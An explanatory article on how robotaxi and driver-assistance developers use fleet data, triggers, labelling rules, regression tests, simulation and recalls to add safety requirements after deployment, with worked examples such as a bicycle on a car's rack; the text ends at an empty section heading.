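# Fleet data, post-incident software fixes and the requirements of automated driving

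## Requirements, training data and the long tail

An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a robotaxi, is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within set conditions, without anyone having to watch the road. Companies that run robotaxis improve them largely by searching the fleet's records for situations the software handled badly, adding examples to its training data and tests, and sending new software to the vehicles. Each addition acts as a requirement written after the system was already on public roads. People who study road safety disagree about this practice. Some think it converges, because the situations still missing become rarer. Others call it patching after harm, and a third group accepts it only within limits that engineers set down in advance.

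Driver assistance is a different product from an automated driving system (ADS), though the two can look much the same from the passenger seat. Driver assistance software steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. In its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, draws the line between Levels 2 and 3 of an industry scale that ends at Level 5. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, with a human ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such human within its conditions, and a Level 5 system has no limiting conditions. An ADS with a safety operator in the seat is still an ADS. CTV News reported that the first worldwide ADS regulations, which a UN forum adopted in June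 2026, exclude driver assistance.

The distinction matters here because a supervising driver can sometimes catch a mistake that the engineers did not foresee. Without one, the car can make that mistake on the road with no driver to correct it.

The "set conditions" make up the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions a driving system is designed for. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, also includes time of day and the presence or absence of particular road features. A developer might confine its ADS to one city, below 70 km/h, with no snow. According to University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, the developer must then show that the vehicle drives safely inside those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and can then reach a safe state. A developer who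 cannot show this may have to narrow the conditions further. An ODD therefore reduces what engineers have to consider, but it does not list what can happen within those conditions, which includes nearly everything people do in streets, even if the ODD is limited to dry streets at noon.

### What a requirement does

A requirement states what a system must do or must never do, in terms that engineers can check. Safety engineers write requirements before the design. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the sequence that carmakers follow under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics and software. Engineers list the hazards, such as following another vehicle too closely, and assess the risk of each. They then set a safety goal for each hazard and refine it in steps until it is specific enough to program and test. The result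 might be a rule that at 50 km/h the gap to the car ahead must never drop below ten metres for more than one second (the figures are invented).

Every such requirement is linked up to the hazard and down to the design, the code and the test. NASA's *SWE-052* requires project managers to maintain these links in both directions. Reviewers can follow them down to find requirements that nobody built or tested, and up to find "orphans", pieces of design or code linked to no requirement. The team must then decide whether each orphan is unnecessary or a requirement is missing. Carmakers put the whole chain into a safety case, a documented argument that the list of hazards is complete enough and that the evidence covers each one. People who did not build the system can read the safety case and object before the vehicle is driven.

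All of this starts from identified hazards. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that this starting point and the assumption of human supervision found throughout the industry's standards are poorly suited to vehicles that drive themselves in an open world.

### Components that learn from examples

A second difficulty is that the software of an ADS has to recognise what is around the vehicle, and nobody can write down a rule for doing this. Developers therefore use machine learning. They show a neural network a very large number of labelled examples and adjust it until its output agrees with the labels. Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Rules seem to capture human categories of this kind only partly, and people need examples to convey the rest.

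Without a full specification, engineers can't use many of the usual methods for checking software. Salay and Czarnecki calculated the weighted share of the methods recommended by ISO 26262 that an engineer could still apply. With no specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods were unusable, even for software whose workings a person can read. Neural networks are not readable in that way. For unreadable software that does have a specification, only about a quarter of the verification methods were still usable, but 97% of the testing methods were. Engineers must therefore rely mostly on testing to check a neural network, and testing requires some prior account of right and wrong answers.

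Developers get that account from the training set, the labelling rules, and the tests with their pass marks, none of which looks much like a requirements document. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes the training set as an "implicit specification" of what the perception software should detect, though not a mathematically precise one. The labelling rules tell the people who draw boxes around pedestrians whether to include a man on a scooter, a woman behind a shop window, or a child whose legs are all that is visible under a parked van. Each rule determines how the vehicle will treat such a person, whether or not its author considered it a safety decision. Outside driving, *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) reports that developers who build on language models increasingly encode requirements directly as reference datasets,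 scoring rubrics and thresholds.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a more orderly method, in which engineers derive data requirements from each safety requirement and from the ODD. If the ODD includes night driving, a dataset with no night images is incomplete, and an engineer can find that gap by inspecting the data. The paper also warns against splitting consecutive frames of one video between the training and test sets, because the network is then tested on images nearly identical to those it was trained on. But the documents this method starts from themselves lack detail. Practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) struggled to specify requirements upfront and relied on scenarios and ODDs instead. They also found it hard to specify edge cases and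 to write specifications for data and labels.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute for written requirements. A written rule can cover an unlimited number of situations, including ones its author never imagined, whereas a training set is a finite collection of particular cases, in which dangerous ones tend to be scarce because they are scarce on the road. Good performance on the training set proves little, since the training process adjusted the network until it performed well there. An omission is also much harder to spot in a million images than in a page of text. Philip Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, mentions an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. It had apparently had no training in rain or in construction zones, which is where people wear yellow. The omission had much the same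 effect as a requirement exempting road workers from detection, which any engineer would have rejected had it been written down.

### The long tail

How much these omissions matter depends on how many there are and how often each comes up. Engineers use "the long tail" to mean the many kinds of driving situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Some involve strange objects, while others, as Koopman points out, combine ordinary ones. For example, any good training set will include people, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round.

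Koopman (2018) used a numerical example to show why the shape of the tail matters. Suppose an ADS meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developer drives it for a billion miles, fixing whatever turns up. In one version there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Each kind then turns up about ten times in the billion miles, and with luck the engineers fix them all. In the other version the overall rate starts out the same, but there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Only about 1% of the kinds turn up in the billion miles, and even if the engineers fix all of those perfectly, the vehicle still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles. Fixing half of the kinds would take about 69 billion miles. Koopman made up the numbers to illustrate the point, and in his slides he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution"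 as a description of the real world.

An over-the-air (OTA) update is new software that a company sends to its vehicles wirelessly. A recall is the legal process by which a manufacturer reports and remedies a safety defect, often through a software update. The two overlap. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith explains in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls* (2024) that in US law an update is a recall if it repairs a safety problem, but not if it improves a system that was already reasonably safe.

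### Requirements written afterwards

A retrospective requirement is a requirement that engineers first made explicit after the deployed system had met the situation it covers.

In this definition, "met" covers near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, as well as crashes. "Deployed" excludes failures that engineers find in development. For example, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, used an automatic search to vary the scenarios facing a simulated braking system. They found that it failed in some cases with small children, with people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. A requirement based on those results would come from a failure, but one found without putting a real child at risk.

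"Explicit" is the hardest term to define. Every developer starts with the goal of not hitting people. The UN regulations go further and require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Read broadly, a statement like that covers every possible situation, so no requirement would ever count as new. An explicit requirement therefore has to be specific enough to check. A workable test is whether an engineer could have used the documents as they stood the day before the event (the requirements, the ODD, the labelling rules and the stored tests) to judge whether the vehicle's behaviour was right or wrong. Three invented cases show how the test works.

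A hot-air balloon lands beside a country road, leaving its rope hanging across the lane at windscreen height, and the ADS drives into the rope. The developer's documents require the vehicle to stop for other vehicles, people, animals, and debris on the road surface above a certain size. A rope in the air is none of these, so the documents don't specify what the vehicle should do. When the developer adds "ropes and cables hanging across the lane" to the list, with matching images and a simulated test, it has written a retrospective requirement.

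In the second case, an ADS is waiting at a red light when an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind. One rule forbids the vehicle to cross the stop line on red, and another requires it to clear the way for emergency vehicles. Engineers wrote both rules before launch and tested each separately, but nobody decided which comes first. The car stays put and the ambulance loses a minute. Everything in the scene was familiar, but a requirement setting the order of priority was missing, and the developer writes it after the event.

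Suppose an ADS drives through a red light because the sun is low behind the signal. The requirement to stop at red has been there from the start, the ODD includes evenings, and there is a test for red lights, so the required behavior was clear and the software failed to follow it. Engineers may well respond as they did to the balloon, by collecting several thousand images of traffic lights against a low sun and adding a test. Here, though, they are repairing the software and improving the check on an old requirement, not adding a retrospective one.

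Bennaceur and colleagues use a formula from requirements engineering that makes the difference visible:

D, S ⊨ R

Here D stands for the assumptions about the surroundings, S for the specification of what the machine does, and R for the requirements. The formula means that wherever D holds, a machine that behaves as S specifies will satisfy R. A failure shows that this is not true of the current D, S and R, and engineers can respond by changing any of them. The red light case requires a change to S, through new training data or different settings. The ambulance case requires a more precise R. For the balloon, the developer could add a new R, or revise D and keep its vehicles off that road during the balloon season. Bennaceur and colleagues similarly treat extreme fog as a sign that the developer defined the ODD too loosely.

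The red-light case is easy to misclassify, partly because of the term "edge case". Koopman defines any ADS mistake not caused by defective equipment as an edge case, since the training must have been insufficient for that situation. This is a reasonable way to talk about data, and it makes the low sun an edge case like the others. But it does not establish whether anyone had already specified what the vehicle must do. A company that describes a run red light as a rare edge case may be right about its training set and still have violated a requirement that existed from the start of the project.

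Hindsight can also lead investigators to blame missing requirements. Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software Failures*, criticise investigators who infer that a requirement was missing because engineers would have fixed the problem had they known of it. Their main example is an airliner engine that shut down shortly after take-off when both channels of its electronic controller failed. One channel had a memory fault that looked like a wrong assumption in the software, and the manufacturer issued a software change. The other had cracked solder joints, and both channels used the same type of resistor, so heat could damage both in the same way. An investigation that treated the incident as a gap in the software requirements would have missed the solder. Johnson and Holloway also compare studies of the sources of software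 faults. Requirements accounted for 40% of incidents in one study, 24% of bug reports in another and 8% in a third. Johnson and Holloway attribute the difference between the last two to the categories the researchers used. Counts of missing requirements in automated driving are likely to vary for the same reason.

Sorting the failures matters because the two kinds reveal different problems. If the software keeps running a red light, engineers learn about the quality of their repairs. They learn how much is still missing from their requirements from failures involving balloons and ambulances, and each requirement they add from service follows at least one encounter on a public road. Koopman's short-tailed world contains a hundred such encounters, and his long-tailed one contains a hundred thousand. He thinks developers need to catch only enough of them that people will accept the remaining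 risk, which he says is "perhaps" possible. It is unclear whether adding requirements from experience will eventually exhaust the surprises or leave the public to find them.

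## How field events become training data, tests and updates

Engineers find failures in fleet data, add examples and tests, retrain the network and redeploy it, then repeat the cycle, which they call a data engine. Morris (2019) reports in *Andrej Karpathy Talks Tesla Autopilot & Multi-Task Learning* that Karpathy, who then led AI at Tesla, described repeating the cycle until the network is accurate enough. The robotaxi operator Waymo calls its version a flywheel, and Abbaspour and colleagues list similar cycles at Aurora, Momenta and Rivian.

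Tesla and Waymo have both described in some detail how they turn field events into training data, tests and updates. Nearly all Teslas on the road have driver assistance, so a person sits in the driver's seat, and engineers can compare the software's output with what that person did. Waymo's cars use an ADS with nobody at the wheel, so Waymo needs another way to tell when a car drove badly.

### A bicycle on the back of a car

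One of Tesla's examples is a car carrying a bicycle on a rear rack. A network that has learned cars and bicycles from ordinary pictures of each may report both, so the software has to plan around a bicycle that is apparently doing 100 km/h half a metre behind a car. It might hang back to give the cyclist room, or brake when the bicycle swings sideways as the car changes lane. (The figures and the reactions are invented.)

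According to Towards AI, a website on machine learning, Tesla's remedy was to collect images of such cars from the fleet and label each one as a single car. If the labelling instructions had said only to mark every car and every bicycle, labellers could have either marked the bicycle separately or treated it as part of the car. The new rule is a modest retrospective requirement because it settles a question that the old instructions left open.

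Engineers first have to learn that there is a problem. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent that goes back to a 2018 application, lists events that can prompt a car to keep a recording, such as braking, a sharp turn of the wheel, or the driver switching off the automated driving feature. If one such recording shows a car with a bicycle on the back, the engineers have to search the fleet for more, because retraining a network needs many examples with different bicycles, racks and lighting.

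### Triggers

A trigger is a rule or small classifier in the vehicle that decides which moments to record and upload. To make one, as Karpathy describes it, engineers start with perhaps a hundred or a thousand images of bicycles on racks, plus others without them. They run these through a copy of the network that the cars already use for driving, and take the output of a layer partway through. This output is a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in one of the patent's examples, that describes the image before the network has settled on an answer. The classifier learns to tell the two groups of images apart from these numbers. In its simplest form it calculates

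score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The classifier multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. A score near +1 means the image probably shows a bicycle on a rack, and a score near −1 means it probably doesn't. The car uploads the image if the score exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. The car already has to compute x to drive, so the trigger adds very little computation.

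Engineers can attach conditions to a trigger, such as recording at most once every 30 minutes or only at dawn and dusk. They send the trigger to the cars over the air as a small file, without changing the software that drives. Karpathy's example is a trigger for cobbled streets that starts returning pictures within minutes. A car might store up to a hundred triggers and run 20 to 40 at a time. It could switch on the one for tunnel exits when the map shows a tunnel ahead. Triggers work whether or not the automated driving is on. Each upload includes details such as the location, the speed, the score and the software version. This description comes from a patent, which sets out what an inventor wants to protect, so Tesla's cars may differ in the details.

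A trigger describes a suspected hazard, such as a bicycle on a rack, in a form that a car can search for. Someone at the company chooses the hazard, but the trigger doesn't specify what the car should do when it finds one.

The choice of threshold matters because the fleet produces so much data. In the early 2026 talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), the head of the company's AI team, said that the fleet can produce 500 years of driving data every day, or about 1.6 billion ten-second clips. A trigger that fires wrongly on one clip in 100,000 would still send in about 16,000 useless clips a day. Engineers can raise the threshold, but then they lose the examples the network most needs, such as the bicycle under a tarpaulin and the one with its front wheel off. The system in Karpathy's patent lets some wrong images through, and reviewers discard them.

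The same search works for objects that the network already recognizes but detects unreliably. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Karpathy's team used the fleet to collect tens of thousands of images of stop signs partly hidden by leaves.

### Labels and tests

Once the images arrive, a person or a large, accurate network checks that each one shows a bicycle on a rack. Labellers then mark the objects in it. CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines an Unfathomable Amount of Data* (2021) reported that Tesla employed more than 1,000 labellers, who had moved from marking single images to marking video in "vector space", a model of the scene around the car. Karpathy divided the work between computers, which he considered good at geometry, and people, whom he considered good at saying what things are.

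A labelling rule has to specify what a category includes. If a bicycle on a car's rack counts as part of the car, the rule must also cover a bicycle in the front rack of a bus, which the patent also mentions. A bicycle that has just fallen off the rack has become debris. A cyclist holding on to the back of a van is still a cyclist, though from some angles the image looks much like one of a bicycle on a rack. Each of these decisions affects how the car behaves. codecompass00's *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* quotes Karpathy as saying that "most of the programming is in the form of these datasets".

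The best-known figures for the scale of this work date from 2021, when Tesla had just removed the radar from some new cars and needed a network that could judge distance and speed from cameras alone. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* reports that the fleet was running 221 triggers, each set up by hand, and that the team went through the loop seven times. The final dataset took up 1.5 petabytes and held one million ten-second clips with six billion labelled objects. That is about 6,000 labels per clip, far too many to draw by hand. Very large networks, too slow to run in a car, did much of the labelling, with help from the old radar measurements and human annotators. The clips total about 116 days of video, an amount of driving that the fleet completes in under a minute at the rate Elluswamy gave five years later.

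Tesla has since changed what the network learns. Elluswamy described a single network that takes in camera video, sound, the navigation route and the car's speed, and outputs steering and acceleration. Training such a network no longer requires someone to draw a box around the bicycle. A training example can pair a clip with what a human driver did in it, or with whichever action scored best. Elluswamy argued for this approach on the grounds that separate rules interfere with each other. If the only way around a puddle is through the oncoming lane, a rule to avoid puddles and a rule to keep out of that lane don't determine what the car should do, and the right choice depends on how far ahead it can see.

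He has a point, but when the training data is ten thousand clips of people driving calmly behind bicycles on racks, there is no written labelling rule for a reviewer to object to. Tesla still searches for particular cases. Merritt's (2025) summary of a talk Elluswamy gave that October lists triggers for complex intersections and unpredictable behaviour, and in 2026 Elluswamy mentioned school buses and fire engines. Abbaspour and colleagues put the fleet's total at over nine billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026.

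Failures also go into the tests. In the cycle that Dynamically Typed describes, engineers turn wrong predictions into "unit tests", which are small stored checks with known right answers. Towards AI sensibly puts this step before the search of the fleet, so that the standard is fixed before the engineers have seen how well the new network does. For the bicycle, a test might consist of 500 clips and a rule that the network must report one vehicle and no cyclist in at least 99% of the frames (again, invented figures). This is the step at which the requirement becomes a pass criterion that software can fail. The criterion also allows some errors. At 30 frames a second, a network that is right in 99% of frames may still report a phantom cyclist every three or four seconds, so whoever chose 99% has decided that the rest of the software can cope with that.

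### Shadow mode, replay and simulation

Shadow mode means running software in a vehicle without letting it control the vehicle, to compare its output with what happened. Tesla used it for its cut-in predictor, which estimates whether a car in the next lane is about to move into the Tesla's lane. Clips where the predictor was wrong go back into the training set, and they need no labeller because the end of each clip, a few seconds after the prediction, shows whether the other car moved over. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019), an account of an investor event that April, reported that Tesla had switched the predictor on about three months earlier, after a period in shadow mode.

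The record of what happened is an excellent standard for a prediction like this one. It is less useful as a standard for decisions about how to drive, because it shows only what the driver chose to do, and the driver may have been speeding or looking at a phone.

A more fundamental limitation is that shadow mode can't show how other road users would have responded to the software's driving, because each recording contains only their responses to the human's. Suppose the software would have slowed to let a car in, but the human driver kept going and closed the gap, so the other car stayed where it was. The comparison counts the software's prediction that the car would move in as a false alarm. But if the software had been in control, the gap would have opened and the other driver might well have taken it.

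Log replay, in which engineers feed recorded sensor data to a new version of the software, has the same weakness. It works well for the bicycle, because the bicycle looks the same whatever the network outputs. It fails as soon as the new version brakes or steers differently from the car that made the recording. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares it to stepping into a video in which the surrounding traffic keeps moving but doesn't react to you. Waymo therefore relies on closed-loop simulation, where the other road users react to what the software does.

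Tesla has built a simulator of this kind from a neural network. Given the current video and a steering or pedal action, it generates the next frames for all eight cameras. The driving network responds to those frames with another action, and the cycle repeats. Elluswamy showed how the team uses the simulator to check a fix. A Tesla had driven rather close to someone walking a dog, and the driver had intervened. The engineers recreated the scene, put a newer driving network in it, and saw the car steer away from the pedestrian. They can also change a scene, for example by making another vehicle behave badly in a clip where nothing went wrong.

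The recreated scene lacked a stop sign that was in the original. Elluswamy said this wasn't the important detail, which seems right for a test of the distance to a pedestrian. But the omission would ruin a test of how fast the car approaches the junction. So a person still has to decide which features of an event the test must preserve, and that decision is part of the requirement. The simulator also learned its simulated reactions from past traffic, so they may be inaccurate for a while if people behave differently around a car with nobody in it.

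### Waymo's Critic

Waymo's cars have no human driver to compare against, so Waymo uses a model to judge the driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three models. The Driver operates the car, the Simulator generates traffic for it to practise in, and the Critic evaluates the driving. Waymo trains a large version of each, then uses it to train a smaller one that is efficient enough to run in a car or on records of hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

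The models work together in two loops. In the inner loop, the Driver tries different actions in simulation and receives rewards and penalties. In the outer loop, the Critic reviews records from the fleet's driving on the road and flags poor driving. Waymo then generates better ways to handle the same events and trains the Driver on them. The Simulator tests the new version, and the Critic checks that the problem is gone. Waymo releases the software to the cars once it has completed its safety process and found no unreasonable risk.

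If a Waymo car braked hard for the bicycle on the rack of the vehicle ahead, the Critic might flag the braking as unnecessary. The new training example would be the same few seconds with the car continuing smoothly behind that vehicle. The requirement not to brake in this situation could then enter the system without anyone having labelled a bicycle.

The definition of poor driving therefore depends on the Critic. According to Waymo's 2026 post, the Critic assesses safety, compliance with traffic law, the smoothness of turns and the comfort of braking. Riders and local communities also report problems. The abstract of a Waymo talk at the Embedded Vision Summit in May 2026 says that the Critic measures performance against safety requirements. This suggests that written requirements exist, although neither of Waymo's posts lists them. Waymo acknowledges that without a good Critic the Driver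 could end up "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains because the Driver and the Critic both start from the same underlying model. If that model represents an object badly, the Driver may respond to it wrongly and the Critic may fail to detect the error.

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail how Waymo finds rare scenes. To build a public research dataset of 4,021 clips, they first sorted driving records into 11 categories, such as construction, cyclists, and debris on the road. Most categories had specific criteria, which for cyclists were riders losing control nearby and encounters with a group of riders. They could search for these events using automatic labels already attached to the records. A further category, "Spotlight", held scenes that Google's Gemini model had found when asked to look for particular unusual objects. An engineer could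 presumably find bicycles on racks this way without training a trigger.

As a check, they ran the search on 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. It picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the total, or one mile in 3,000. That figure is better described as the share of miles that matched criteria somebody had already thought of, although people sometimes quote figures like it as the frequency of the long tail. A scene that fits none of the criteria, and contains no object that anyone asked Gemini to find, counts as ordinary driving.

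The dataset's scoring rules show how much a test result can depend on the pass criterion. Raters scored three possible paths for the car in each scene. Each path starts with ten points and loses two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults. Xu and colleagues treat six as the lowest score for a path that is safe and feasible. By these rules, a path whose only fault is a near miss scores eight and passes.

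A new model earns a score by producing a path close to one of the rated ones:

score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here s is the raters' mark for a path, and d is the distance between that path and the model's, as a multiple of the permitted error. At normal speeds, three seconds ahead, the permitted error is one metre sideways and four metres lengthwise. Within those limits, d is at most 1 and the model gets the full mark, even though a metre sideways is a lot when passing a cyclist. At twice the permitted error, it gets a tenth of the mark. The model is scored against all three paths and keeps the best result, with a minimum of four. These rules are for a research competition, and Waymo has separate criteria for releasing software.

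### Failures that the search misses

A search for disagreements between driver and software misses the mistakes that both make. For example, a driver might pass a parked van too fast and too close while a child is standing behind it, and the software, running in shadow mode, would have done the same. If the child doesn't step out and nobody brakes, the car uploads nothing, because the software's output matches what the driver did.

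Motional's *Technically Speaking Offline Perception* describes a check that doesn't depend on the human driver. Motional, which also develops automated vehicles, runs a second perception system on the recordings. This system can use data from before and after each moment. If a pedestrian walks behind a tree and comes out on the other side, it can infer that the pedestrian was there throughout, whereas the system in the car may have lost track. Motional finds difficult cases by searching for places where the two systems' outputs differ. That would catch the child behind the van if she later stepped out, even if the driver never noticed her. It is less likely to help with something neither system has learned to detect, such as a rope hanging in the air.

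Triggers can also miss objects. Karpathy notes that a classifier trained on a few hundred examples may fail to recognise the object from an unfamiliar angle. The patent addresses this by using location. Once enough cars have sent images from one place, the server can instruct every passing car to upload images, whatever its trigger's score. This works for a tyre lying on a slip road, but not for a bicycle on a moving car, which will have left by then.

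Triggers can also miss objects that the driving network has never learned, such as a rope. A learned trigger uses intermediate values from that network, and if those values are nearly the same with and without the rope, no choice of trigger weights will separate the two cases. General triggers, which respond to hard braking or to the driver taking over, may still catch the event, but only if somebody reacted to the rope in time or hit it.

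Elluswamy said that collecting all of the fleet's data and filtering it afterwards would be a tremendous waste, so Tesla's cars select what to send. Although Tesla has many more cars than Waymo, a new trigger can find bicycles on racks only from the day it reaches those cars. Xu and colleagues could search past driving because Waymo had kept the records.

Some failures do not appear until the software is driving alone. Waymo writes that driving alone reveals "novel situations that humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". A safety driver who sees an awkward moment coming may nudge the wheel before it develops, so nobody learns what the car would have done. Waymo has a commercial reason to stress this, since in the same passage it dismisses turning driver assistance into an ADS by gradual improvement, which is close to Tesla's plan. But Waymo also simulates billions of miles,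 so it is being frank about the limits of its own testing. If Waymo is right, some requirements can only be written after the software has driven on public roads with nobody there to correct it.

### Releasing the new software

Retraining a network changes a very large number of its internal weights, so a version that handles bicycles on racks correctly may have become worse at something unrelated, or at something similar, such as handling a cyclist riding right behind a car. A regression is a behaviour that worked before a software change and fails after it. To catch regressions, developers keep a regression suite, a set of stored tests that every new version must pass before release. They add a test for each failure they repair. The suite is the closest thing the loop produces to a list of retrospective requirements, because an engineer can read it to see what the company has decided its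 cars must do.

Developers can decide whether a new software version passes by its total score or by treating each test as a requirement. Suppose that, in a suite of 10,000 scenarios, the new version gets 40 right that the old one got wrong, and gets 12 wrong that the old one got right. The new version has the better total, but if each test is a requirement, it has violated 12 of them and should not be released. Developers can reasonably count a jerky stop towards the total and treat avoiding a collision with a pedestrian as a requirement, but they have to sort the tests beforehand.

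Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the review that the company carries out before any safety-relevant software update, move into a new area or introduction of a new vehicle. The review uses twelve acceptance criteria, on the grounds that no single measure can establish that an ADS is safe. They cover whether the software meets its stated requirements, how well it performs in the places where it will be used, whether Waymo has reduced the known risks, and whether monitoring is in place to catch new ones. A steering committee and a safety board oversee the decision and compare the remaining risk with targets Waymo set in advance. After release, Waymo checks its predictions against what happens on the road.

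A normal release bundles many changes and goes through the whole process. A hotfix is a small, urgent change that a company sends out by itself, usually after a narrower set of tests. For the bicycle, engineers could spend an afternoon writing a hotfix that ignores any bicycle less than a metre from a car and moving at the same speed. This would remove the phantom cyclists, but the software would also ignore the real cyclist holding on to the back of the van. Retraining the network takes longer, but it can use every difference between the two cases that is visible in the images. The company has to weigh another few weeks of unnecessary braking against the risk of a rule that it had little time to test. Often the safest quick change is to narrow the ODD so that the cars avoid the problem until the proper repair is ready.

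In a staged release, the company sends the new version to a few vehicles first, watches them, and then extends it to the rest. Suppose 50 cars each drive 200 miles a day for a week, or 70,000 miles in total. A new fault that occurs once every 10,000 miles will show up about seven times, and the company can stop the release. A fault that occurs once every million miles has only about a 7% chance of appearing that week. Staging therefore protects the public against frequent regressions but offers little protection against rare ones, which will usually turn up after the whole fleet has the new version.

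After an update, engineers can keep monitoring with the trigger for bicycles on racks. Each upload records the software version, so they can compare how the old and new versions respond to what the trigger finds. The patent allows for different thresholds and conditions, so engineers can also widen the search to other cases they think of, such as motorcycles on trailers or kayaks on roofs.

### What a US defect report records

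Manufacturers release most updates without telling any outside body. When an update counts as a recall, however, the manufacturer must file a report with NHTSA under Part 573 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It has five working days to do so after deciding that a defect affects safety. In the report, the manufacturer must identify the affected vehicles or equipment, describe the defect, explain the planned remedy, and give a chronology of the main events that led to its decision. The chronology must include a summary of warranty claims and field reports, with the dates they were received.

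The chronology is especially useful to outsiders judging the loop because it shows when the company first received a sign of the problem and how long it took to act. Companies rarely publish this information about a trigger or a new test. However, the chronology starts with what the company noticed, so it leaves out anything the company's own search missed.

NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter acknowledging a recall report from Waymo, describes a defect that might let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed, increasing the risk of a crash. The recall covered 3,871 of Waymo's driving systems. Waymo filed the report on June 12, and the software remedy was still in development when NHTSA replied five days later. In the meantime, Waymo had restricted freeway driving.

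In terms of the formula D, S ⊨ R, Waymo first changed D (the conditions in which its cars operate) and left S (the software's behaviour) for later. According to the letter, the planned remedy is an update that will detect when a car is in a construction zone and avoid entering one. This is worded much like a requirement and, unlike most requirements the loop produces, it is public. But engineers could not test software against it, because it doesn't define a construction zone or specify how often the car may fail to recognise one. Those details will be in Waymo's labelling rules and regression suite, which Part 573 does not require a company to file.

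After a recall, the manufacturer sends NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, mainly to show how many of the affected vehicles have received the remedy. That number is very important when owners have to bring their cars to a garage. A robotaxi company that updates its own fleet over the air can reach 100% within days, but that figure does not show whether the new software keeps the cars out of construction zones.

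## The case that the loop converges

Engineers at Tesla, Waymo and Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance and automated driving technology, have all argued in some form that repeating this loop can make the remaining failures steadily rarer. Put together from their talks and papers, the argument has four premises:

- A fix reaches every vehicle in the fleet.
- The fleet meets common failures first, so those still to come are rarer.
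- A network trained on some examples of a situation also learns to handle similar ones.
- Most lessons come from events that hurt nobody.

If all of these premises are true, engineers will eventually cover nearly everything that matters, with little harm to the public. The premise about similar situations is the hardest to defend. Mobileye's engineers think the loop needs redesigning to work fast enough.

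### One fix for every vehicle

When a reporter asked in 2015 what set Tesla's Autopilot apart, chief executive Elon Musk answered, "When one car learns something, they all learn it" (Fortune, 2015). Waymo (2023) described its own updates similarly, "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet".

The learning happens at the company, not in the car, but it still gives automated cars an advantage over human drivers because every car can receive the same fix. Someone who nearly knocks a cyclist down with a car door may check the mirror for the rest of her life, but her neighbours won't learn from it, and next year's new drivers will start with no experience. Tesla ships its driving software to 1.3 million vehicles, according to Elluswamy. Fleet-wide sharing is the safest of the four premises, although a staged release takes time to reach every vehicle, and a new mistake spreads the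 same way as a fix.

### Common failures first

Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week. A failure that occurs once every 10,000 miles will appear about 200 times in the first week, while one that occurs once every 100 million miles will take about a year to appear. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would take 10,000 years to encounter the rarer failure. By the time the engineers see it, they should have fixed the common one. Waymo says that its cars now handle "one in a million events" every week.

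Musk wrote in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because "reality has a super long tail of complexity". CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quoted the post and noted that Tesla had logged nearly 6 billion miles by the end of September 2025. The fleet has since passed 10 billion. Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD* reported at that point that an unsupervised version of the software still did not seem close. Tesla did have robotaxis running with nobody inside in Austin, Houston and Dallas by June 2026, so Musk was not entirely wrong, but there is no reason to expect anything special at 10 billion miles. In Koopman's long-tailed example, a fleet that had driven that far would have met only about a tenth of the kinds of surprise.

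Road data provide some weak evidence that failures get rarer. Fortune (2025) examined Musk's claim of "exponential improvement" using reports that Tesla owners had submitted to a tracking website. In city driving, the distance between critical interventions had risen from 21 miles to 40, which is nearly double but still very poor for a car with no driver. The overall figures for the older software also included versions from before Tesla switched to a fully end-to-end neural network, so part of the overall gain may have come from the redesign rather than the loop.

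### Lessons from events that hurt nobody

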